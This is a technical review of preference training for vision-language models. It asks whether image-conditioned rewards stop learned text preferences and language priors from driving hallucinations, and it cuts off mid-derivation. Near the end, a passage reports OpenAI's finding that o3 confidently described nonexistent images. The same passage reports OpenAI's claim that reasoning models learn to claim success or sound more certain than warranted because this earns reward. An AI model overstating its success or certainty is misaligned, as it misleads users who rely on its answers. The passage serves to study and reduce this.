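# Image rewards in preference training of vision-language models: whether they stop language priors from dominating

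## Background: models that answer questions about images, and how preferences train them

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer in ordinary sentences. Many papers call this a "multimodal large language model", or MLLM. The answers often contain hallucinations, which here means statements about the image that the image contradicts or does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check 146 answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's most advanced vision-language model, and found hallucinations in 45.9% of them.

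Developers try to reduce hallucination with preference training. They collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the other. A model can learn many of these preferences from the wording alone, so several research groups have added an image reward, a training signal that depends on which image accompanies the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, call their version "modality-fair". "Fair" here means fair between image and text, so that text preferences do not dominate the training, and does not refer to fairness between groups of people.

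### How the model produces an answer

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to a language model through a small connector. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch. The connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted image and the question as a single sequence and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the sequence before predicting the next.

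Write $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y$ for an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid m, q) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid m, q, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Every term depends on the image, the question and the words so far, but nothing in the formula fixes how much each of them counts. After "a woman sitting on a park", the word "bench" is a good guess with or without a picture.

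The order of training also matters, because the language model has already been trained extensively on text before it is trained with images. Two open models recur in experiments on preference training. LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, combines the image encoder CLIP with the language model Vicuna. Bunny-v1.0-3B combines the encoder SigLIP with the language model Phi-2. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers, while Bunny was trained on 2 million and then 695,000. Preference training comes after both stages and uses much less data, often around 10,000 pairs. Most published comparisons use open models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the far larger commercial systems of 2026.

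### The language prior

A vision-language model's language prior is the answer it would give without the image, based only on the question and the words so far. A person asked "What colour is the banana?" without seeing it will say yellow, and will usually be right. A model can also answer correctly this way, so a correct answer about a yellow banana doesn't show whether the model used the image. Testing that requires an image that contradicts the prior, such as a photograph of a green banana.

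Language priors were a problem before the current models. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed visual question answering as a research task and published about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) then showed how well one could do on that dataset without looking at the images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would score 87%, because the question writers could see the images and mostly asked about things in them. So Goyal and colleagues collected a second, similar image with a different answer for as many questions as they could. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A model with no access to images still scored 48.2%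 and 41.4%.

Image captioning has the same problem. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) compared the errors of captioning models with the predictions of a language model given only the preceding words. One caption put a fork beside a plate of broccoli. The image had no fork, but "fork" was the language model's top prediction for that position. Models that hallucinated more also tended to make more errors of this kind.

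Yu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in newer models by taking the ten most frequent objects in a scene, such as a living room, and measuring how often a model invented them. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% over living rooms. For GPT-4V, the rates were 8.2% and 19.4%. This differs slightly from the banana example, because the model must have used the image to recognise a living room before adding a couch or remote control that living rooms usually contain. A purely textual prior and reading too much into the scene can produce the same false sentence, so counting false sentences does not distinguish them.

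### Direct preference optimization

Nearly all the methods at issue build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for text-only models. Its starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. Suppose each answer $y$ to an input $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

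$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the judges' choices and then used reinforcement learning to find a language model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

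Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from just before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by the reward:

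$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it in practice: with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{270}$ answers of 60 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to solve the equation for the reward instead:

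$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ remains, but it depends only on the input $x$ and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so if both answers respond to the same input, the term cancels exactly.

For a vision-language model the input is the image together with the question, so $x = (m,q)$. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability gives the loss for one pair:

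$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right)$$

This is standard DPO. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of an answer, and their difference is the reward margin. DPO computes these rewards from the language model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

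Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to a reward function any quantity that depends only on the input changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Preference comparisons therefore determine how the implicit rewards for answers to the same input differ, but not how rewards compare across inputs.

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one is 50% for every pair. Each update then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the current rewards rank the rejected answer higher, and almost zero when the preferred answer already leads by a wide margin.

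An answer receives implicit reward only for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, so a fluent answer gets no reward for having been probable already. The constant $\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into reward. To raise the modelled probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one from 50% to 90%, the model has to widen the log-probability gap between them by about 22 when $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wang and colleagues use, and by 4.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. With a small $\beta$, the model therefore moves far from the reference model before the loss levels off.

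### Where the preference pairs come from

A text preference pair consists of an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, two captions that Rohrbach and colleagues give for one photograph would make a typical pair. The preferred answer would be "A woman is talking on a cell phone", and the rejected answer would be "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", because there is no bench in the photograph.

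For the RLHF-V dataset, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead of ranking them. The annotators rewrote the wrong passages in answers that a model called Muffin gave to 1,400 prompts. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%. Because the two answers share most of their wording, they differ largely in details that can be checked against the image. This is an attractive property, but producing the pairs takes human labour.

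For *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) gathered about 80,000 instructions and collected answers to each from four of twelve models. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. The researchers ranked the four answers by their average rating and dropped ties, which left up to six preference pairs per instruction. On 100 sampled comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 83.1% of the time.

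These ratings reflect what is in the image less reliably than human corrections do. Because three scores are averaged, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness beats one rated 3 and 4 if both get full marks on ethics, so the preferred answer in a pair can be the less faithful one. Li and colleagues also observe that the helpfulness and faithfulness scores have similar distributions, and suspect that one influences the other. GPT-4V rated its own answers along with those of the other models, and its answers scored highest by a wide margin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased towards its own traits and towards detailed answers. If the preferred answer is the longer, more polished one, a model can pick it without using the image.

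A cheaper method has models write the answers too. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had an open vision-language model caption each image in detail. A text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, then checked the claims in sampled answers against the caption. It wrote a preferred answer from the claims that agreed and a rejected answer from those that did not. The team built pairs for 21,400 image-prompt combinations this way. The pairs can be no better than the captions, which Liu and colleagues say are weak on fine visual detail.

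### How researchers measure hallucination

The oldest measure still in regular use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions. It covers 80 kinds of everyday object labeled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. A program checks the objects a caption mentions against the image's labels and human-written captions. Response-level CHAIR, usually written CHAIR$_s$, is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Object-level CHAIR, or CHAIR$_i$, is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. Lower is better for both.

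In the example of the woman with the phone, one caption mentions three objects (person, phone, bench), but the bench isn't in the image. The other caption mentions two objects, both real. Over these two captions, CHAIR$_s$ is 1 out of 2 captions, or 50%, and CHAIR$_i$ is 1 out of 5 object mentions, or 20%.

Length strongly affects CHAIR$_s$, because a single hallucinated object makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The one-sentence captions of 2018 had rates between 7.4% and 17.7% on the standard test images, while Wang and colleagues measured 54.7% for the detailed descriptions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the higher rate doesn't show that models got worse. CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by saying less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore pairs CHAIR with recall, the share of the objects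 in the image that the caption mentions.

Five benchmarks supply most of the results on image rewards.

| Benchmark | Size | Task | Who or what judges | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 300 COCO images, 8 prompts | Detailed description | ChatGPT extracts the objects; COCO labels decide | CHAIR at response and object level |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 images, one question each | Open answer | GPT-4, with a human answer and object labels | Score from 0 to 6; hallucination rate |
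| AMBER, generative part | About 1,000 images | Description | A program, with object annotations | CHAIR, object coverage, hallucination rate |
| AMBER, discriminative part | About 15,000 annotations | Short questions on objects, attributes and relations | A program | Accuracy, F1 |
| HallusionBench | 346 images, 1,129 questions | Questions on illusions and misleading premises | GPT-4, with the correct answer | Accuracy per question, per figure and overall |
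| MMStar | 1,500 image-question pairs | Multiple choice | A program, with the answer key | Accuracy over six capabilities |

Object HalBench is an updated version of CHAIR. Yu and colleagues replaced the 2018 word matching with ChatGPT, which they found more precise and more complete, and they divide the number of hallucinating answers by the number of answers that mention any COCO object. Such small choices affect the scores. For the same LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wang and colleagues quote an object-level rate of 25.2% from earlier work and report 15.9% from their own run, although the response-level rates nearly agree (53.6% and 54.7%). A comparison between two methods is much more informative when one team has measured both.

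MMHal-Bench has a broader range of questions, but it is so small that one answer shifts the hallucination rate by a full percentage point. When the rate is near 50%, its standard error is about five points. The judge, GPT-4, may also be unreliable. It works from a reference answer and a list of objects, and Yu and colleagues found these annotations too incomplete for it to detect hallucinations reliably. They kept GPT-4's score for informativeness but had people count the hallucinations. Most later papers use GPT-4 for both.

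AMBER's object coverage is the share of the annotated objects in an image that the description mentions (higher is better). It helps identify models that hallucinate less by saying less. Wang and colleagues found that, before any preference training, Bunny-v1.0-3B covers 75.6% of the objects and hallucinates in 64.9% of its descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B covers 51.8% and hallucinates in 34.7%, so neither model is clearly better at describing images. AMBER's generative part also has a "cognition" score for hallucinations that people would make too. This score comes closer than plain CHAIR to measuring the errors one would expect from a language prior.

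HallusionBench uses Goyal and colleagues' paired-image idea as a test. It asks a model the same question about different figures, some of them altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. Its per-question accuracy gives credit only if the model gets every version right. Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 41.7% of the individual prompts correctly but has a per-question accuracy of only 4.0%. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge instead of GPT-4 to save money.

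MMStar measures general ability, from coarse perception to mathematics. Its questions were picked to require the image, after many popular benchmarks turned out to be full of questions that a text-only model could answer.

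## Why preferences between answers can be learned without the image

In standard DPO, the model can lower the loss without learning which answer fits the image, even though it receives the image with each pair of answers. The loss depends only on the reward margin between the two answers, and training can widen that margin by the same amount for every possible image.

### A reward margin that does not depend on the image

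Take any function $g(y,q)$ that scores an answer from its wording and the question alone. Suppose that training turns the reference model into

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{C(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,e^{g(y,q)}$$

where $C(m,q)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The implicit reward of an answer is then $\beta g(y,q) - \beta \log C(m,q)$. The second term depends on the image, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the reward margin $M$:

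$$M = \beta\,\big[g(y_w,q) - g(y_l,q)\big]$$

The image no longer appears, and because $g$ can be any function of the text, $M$ can be as large as one likes.

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of the preferred answer (its log-probability minus the reference model's) by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, whatever the image. The implicit rewards are then 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. The loss for this pair falls by more than four fifths, from 0.693 to 0.127.

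The gradient of the loss shows how much pressure to change is left:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is the pair's weight. It scales every change that would widen the margin, including any that would make the model use the image more.

| Reward margin $M$ | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-M)$ |
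|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

At a margin of 2, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair pushes the model to use the image about a quarter as strongly as it did at first. If the model reached that margin through wording, using the image as well would lower the loss only slightly.

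In the example of the woman with the phone, the preferred caption leaves out the bench and the rejected caption includes it. A margin of 2 means the odds have shifted toward the preferred caption by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the model learned this from the wording, the shift is just as large for a photograph in which the woman really is sitting on a bench.

A model that learns preferences from the text alone still uses the image. Its probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by a text-only factor, so any effect the image had on the reference model's probabilities carries over. But training on the preference pair adds no new information about images, and a large enough text-only factor can outweigh the image's effect on the answer.

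The wording won't predict every preference, and pairs that break a rule learned from the wording could still push the model towards the image. If the rule gives a pair a margin of −2, that pair has a weight of 0.88, over seven times that of a pair with a margin of 2. The outcome therefore depends on the data. However, a model with billions of parameters can also memorize exceptions. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train for three passes over 10,000 pairs. If each pair of answers appears with only one image, memorizing the text is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

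Training data would prevent a model from learning preferences without the image only if every pair of answers appeared again with a second image for which the other answer is better. A text-only margin of 2 would then produce a loss of 0.127 on one copy and 2.127 on the other. The average, 1.127, is worse than the 0.693 from having learned nothing. Goyal and colleagues' balanced questions work in a similar way, but ordinary preference datasets lack the second image.

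### How well the wording alone predicts the preference

The argument so far shows only that a model could do without the image; how easily depends on how much the wording of real preference pairs reveals about which answer is preferred. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this with separately trained reward models. They took the vision-language model InternVL2-8B, replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. They did this on three datasets: VLFeedback, which contains the GPT-4V-rated answers used to train Silkie; RLHF-V, which contains human corrections; and POVID, whose rejected answers are correct answers into which GPT-4V inserted false statements.

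The researchers then removed the images during training, testing, or both. The table shows the share of held-out pairs each reward model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

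A reward model trained and tested without images ranks the pairs almost as well as one trained and tested with them. The result in the last row is perhaps more worrying, because those models were trained with images and could have learned to rely on them, but lost only 1.2 to 4.6 points when tested without images.

Length is the most obvious cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the accuracy of the text-only models fell slightly but remained high, so these models must rely mostly on subtler cues. In POVID, the inserted falsehoods often add descriptive details that the question didn't ask about. A reward model can learn to score such details lower whether or not they are true. When the researchers lightly reworded both answers in one such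 pair, neither the model with images nor the one without scored the correct answer higher.

The RLHF-V result is more surprising because the two answers in each pair differ so little in wording. A plausible explanation is that models make predictable mistakes. Vision-language models wrote the uncorrected answers, so even with careful human corrections, a reward model could learn which objects these models tend to invent and give lower scores to answers that mention them.

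Cues like these don't carry over well to other data. The reward models averaged 91.4% on held-out pairs from the dataset they had trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The one trained on POVID fell as low as 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Wording might not be the cause of this drop, since the datasets also differ in their questions and in how people or models made the pairs. Li and colleagues therefore used a text-only reward model to split each unfamiliar test set into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. The reward model with images scored on average 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Part of this gap could come from difficult or mislabeled pairs, which both models would tend to get wrong.

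Their attempt at a remedy is stronger evidence. They trained a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and multiplied the normal model's loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the normal model's loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ the text-only model's. A pair that the text-only model ranks easily gets a weight near zero, and a pair that it ranks wrongly counts for much more. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar ones slipped from 91.4% to 90.2%. The pairs themselves were unchanged, so it seems that reliance on wording caused a good part of the original drop.

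The shortcut also affects which answers a reward model selects. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, when it wrote one answer per question. When the researchers had it write 64 answers per question and used the reward model trained on RLHF-V to choose among them, the score fell to 39.9. When they used the reweighted version to choose, the score rose to 44.5.

DPO trains a language model rather than a separate scorer, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But it uses the same Bradley-Terry loss and often the same datasets, so it can learn the same cues.

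### Removing or degrading the images

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with standard DPO on 10,000 Silkie pairs, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The researchers call the problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns to prefer an answer regardless of the image.

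The experiment shows that images were not needed for whatever improvement DPO produced in this setting, but the improvement was small. Bunny scored 2.11 out of 6 before preference training and 2.28 after standard DPO with images. This gain of 0.17 is smaller than the standard error of each average, which is around 0.2 with 96 questions and individual scores that typically vary by about two points. If training with images achieved almost nothing, removing the images could not have reduced the improvement by much.

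The gain looks even less solid when broken down by question type, because the whole net improvement comes from 12 questions about the environment. MMHal-Bench has eight question types with 12 questions each. After DPO with images, Bunny's score on the environment questions rose from 2.25 to 4.25, which alone would raise the overall average by 0.25. Changes in the other seven types together lowered the average by 0.08, with losses on attributes (3.92 to 3.25) and comparisons (2.17 to 1.42).

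Wang and colleagues also found that adding more preference pairs did not improve standard DPO's performance on MMHal-Bench. They take this as a sign that more data won't stop the model from neglecting images. The result is consistent with their explanation, but the dataset could also be unsuitable for Bunny for some other reason.

MMHal-Bench may reward cautious answers as well as answers based on the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) follows the official protocol and counts an answer as hallucinated if GPT-4 rates it below 3. An answer that GPT-4 judges free of hallucination therefore scores at least 3, however little it says. Bunny's average is 2.28, so a model could in principle beat it by giving vague answers without using the image.

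There is some evidence that training against hallucination makes models cautious. Yang and colleagues tested their own version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial part of POPE, which has 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. After training, 95.6% of the model's "yes" answers were correct, up from 89.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Because POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, these figures imply that the share of present objects the model confirmed fell from about 80% to about 68%. Yang and colleagues describe their models as "slightly conservative". We can't tell from the overall score of Wang and colleagues' no-image run whether something similar happened there.

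Jiang and colleagues, who developed MFPO, instead tested LLaVA-1.5 after preference training on text pairs by adding heavy noise to its input images. Across 100 images, the model's performance on the original and degraded versions differed by only 9%. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the model was not using the image and relied on memorized text preferences. In the later version, they concluded more cautiously that the model "seems to lean more towards" memorizing them.

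The later wording is closer to what the test supports, but it may still be too strong. A small gap shows that the model could answer most of these questions about equally well without a clear image. It doesn't show that preference training caused this, because there is no comparison with LLaVA-1.5 before that training. A set of easily guessed questions, like many in the original VQA dataset, would also produce a small gap for almost any model. With only 100 images and one question per image, sampling error alone would allow a true gap of anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

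Jiang and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show how strongly the language model weights each part of the image when it answers. Most of the attention went to the surroundings, not the object in question. This evidence is weaker because the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a vector from the background can carry information about the object. Even at face value, the maps fit better with a model that recognizes the scene and then guesses what is in it, as in the living-room errors that Yu and colleagues measured, than with one that ignores the image.

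A more informative experiment would alter images so that the correct answer changes, then compare the same model's responses before and after preference training. If training had made the model rely more on wording, it would keep its answer to the original image more often after training than before.

### Answers the model would not have written itself

Wang and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of DPO to its objective, while Yang and colleagues attribute them to where the answers come from. Yang and colleagues call an answer "on-policy" if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, so that the model might plausibly have written it, and "off-policy" otherwise. Preferred answers that people or GPT-4V wrote or corrected are often off-policy.

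Their argument starts from the KL divergence in the objective behind DPO. It contains the term

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

which grows without limit if the reference probability approaches zero while the trained model's stays fixed. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on this objective can never learn an answer whose reference probability is close to zero.

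"Never" is too strong for real language models, which give every sequence of tokens some probability, but the obstacle is serious. The formula for the best model under the DPO objective implies, for two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same input $x$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that $a$ is GPT-4V's correction, $b$ is the model's own answer, and the reference model's log-probability is 100 lower for $a$ than for $b$, a difference of one per token if the answers are 100 tokens long. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correction needs a reward margin of 10 to become as likely as the model's own answer. But the gradient weight is about 0.02 at a margin of 4 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so training nearly stops while the model still strongly favours its original answer.

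Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. After ordinary DPO, the revised answers' average log-probability per token had hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model had moved very little from its starting point, with an average KL divergence of 0.039 per token.

Their remedy, OPA-DPO, adds a step before DPO. The model answers a set of prompts, and GPT-4V marks the errors sentence by sentence and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset, to make both likely under the model. They then run DPO with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. They used 4,800 examples. The DPO stage also includes an image preference loss and an anchor loss, both adapted from mDPO.

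Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, go further and have the model write the corrections itself. Object detectors and larger vision-language models check its answer for false objects, attributes and relations. The model then rewrites the answer using their findings and adds missing details, and the checkers examine the new version. The researchers discard any answer that still fails after three attempts. The method, AVES-DPO, trains on the resulting 5,200 pairs with plain DPO and no image loss.

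Lim and colleagues trained the same model on 5,200 pairs with corrections written by GPT-4V. The table combines their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with those of Yang and colleagues. The starting scores differ slightly because the two teams measured them separately.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response-level CHAIR | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
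| *Yang and colleagues* | | | |
| Before training | 55.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections, no DPO | 28.0% | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| DPO without the fine-tuning step | 23.0% | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Full OPA-DPO | 13.0% | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| OPA-DPO without the image loss | 14.7% | 15.4% | 50.7% |
| *Lim and colleagues* | | | |
| Before training | 51.4% | 32.5% | 50.5% |
| DPO on GPT-4V's corrections | 38.4% | 31.7% | not given |
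| DPO on the model's own corrections | 12.2% | 12.6% | 40.8% |

Both teams find that the source of the answers matters a lot. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, leaving out the fine-tuning step almost doubles the AMBER hallucination rate, from 11.6% to 22.6%, while leaving out the image loss raises it only to 15.4%. The smaller effect is hard to interpret because, without the image loss, the model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Some of the benefit may come from the image loss keeping training stable rather than from better use of the image.

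The results of Lim and colleagues are the more serious challenge to the view that DPO needs an image reward, since they cut response-level CHAIR from 51.4% to 12.2% without one. There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The model's own corrections had to pass repeated checks, while Lim and colleagues describe no such filter for GPT-4V's, so the two sets of pairs may differ in accuracy as well as authorship. Object coverage also fell by almost ten points, so the model hallucinates less partly because it mentions fewer objects. This can't fully explain the 7B model's improvement, because its accuracy on AMBER's short questions also rose, from 78.8% to 82.3%. The 13B model's accuracy on those questions stayed at 80.4%.

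### How far the two explanations are compatible

The two explanations are mostly compatible. When GPT-4V writes the preferred answer and the model writes the rejected one, the wording alone can show which answer is preferred. The model can then reduce the loss by moving slightly towards GPT-4V's style, without checking any facts. If the model writes both answers, that cue mostly disappears, and more of the remaining differences are factual. So Lim and colleagues' results are also roughly what one would expect if wording cues were the problem.

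The two failures also share a cause. The gradient weight shrinks once the margin is wide enough, whether the margin came from the image, from style, or from a tiny increase in the probability of an answer that the model will still never write.

But on-policy data can't make the margin depend on the image, because the derivation with $g(y,q)$ holds for any pair of answers, whoever wrote them. A model trained on its own corrected answers could still learn which objects it tends to invent and avoid mentioning them, which would lower both its hallucination rate and its object coverage. The results of AVES-DPO are consistent with some learning of this kind.

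The off-policy explanation also casts doubt on the no-image experiment. The answers in the Silkie data come from a pool of other models, so many of the pairs were probably off-policy for Bunny. DPO may therefore have learned little from them, with or without the images. Repeating the experiment with answers that Bunny generated itself would help separate the explanations. If training without images still worked as well as training with them, the problem would lie in the objective, even with on-policy pairs. If it worked clearly worse, on-policy pairs would be enough to make DPO use the image.

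On balance, the published numbers suggest that the data are the larger cause of hallucination in these small models. They don't show whether better data also make the models rely more on the image.

### When the image is missing altogether

Larger commercial systems go through different and mostly undisclosed training, so results from Bunny and LLaVA are weak evidence about them. *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's launch announcement of August 2025, reports a test of two such systems that removed all images from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 still gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's system card for the model, *GPT-5*, lists its reasoning version as the successor to o3.

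OpenAI presents this as a matter of honesty, not of language priors. It says reasoning models can learn during training to claim success at a task, or to sound more certain than they are, because doing so earns reward. This resembles the DPO problem in that, if a confident answer earns reward whether or not the model used the image, training does not reward checking the image.

The improvement from 86.7% to 9% is large, but it concerns a fairly easy case, in which a model only has to notice that there is no image and say so. A model could do this reliably and still call a green banana yellow when given a photograph of it. OpenAI also ran the test on its own models, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the figures don't establish how newer systems behave.

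## The image reward: one answer scored under two images

A model can learn to tell the two answers in a text preference pair apart by their wording. An image preference pair contains one answer and two images, so the model can tell the better side from the worse only by the image. Wang and colleagues' mDPO adds a loss on such pairs to standard DPO. Jiang and colleagues use the same loss in MFPO, with different rejected images.

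### The image preference loss

Write $m'$ for the rejected image, which may be a cropped, noisy or otherwise altered copy of the true image $m$. The image preference loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m',q)}\right)$$

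The first term inside the brackets, which also appears in standard DPO, is the implicit reward of the preferred answer under the true image. The second is the implicit reward of the same answer under the rejected image. Their difference is the image margin, $M_{\text{image}}$, which does not depend on the rejected answer $y_l$.

For example, suppose a photograph has the caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and a crop of it cuts out the phone. The loss falls if training raises the caption's probability more with the full photograph than with the crop. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives the same kind of comparison from the Bradley-Terry model, with a judge who sees one question and answer with two images and picks the image that matches them better.

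Rearranging the terms makes it clearer what the margin measures:

$$M_{\text{image}} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m',q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m',q)}\right]$$

One logarithm compares the answer's probability under the two images for the model in training, and the other does the same for the reference model. The margin is therefore the increase in the answer's dependence on the image since training began. It starts at zero for every model, even one that already relied heavily on the image.

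Suppose again that training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a text-only factor $e^{g(y,q)}$. In standard DPO, that factor could produce a margin of any size. Here the answer is the same on both sides, so $g(y_w,q)$ cancels and the margin is

$$M_{\text{image}} = \beta\big[\log C(m',q) - \log C(m,q)\big]$$

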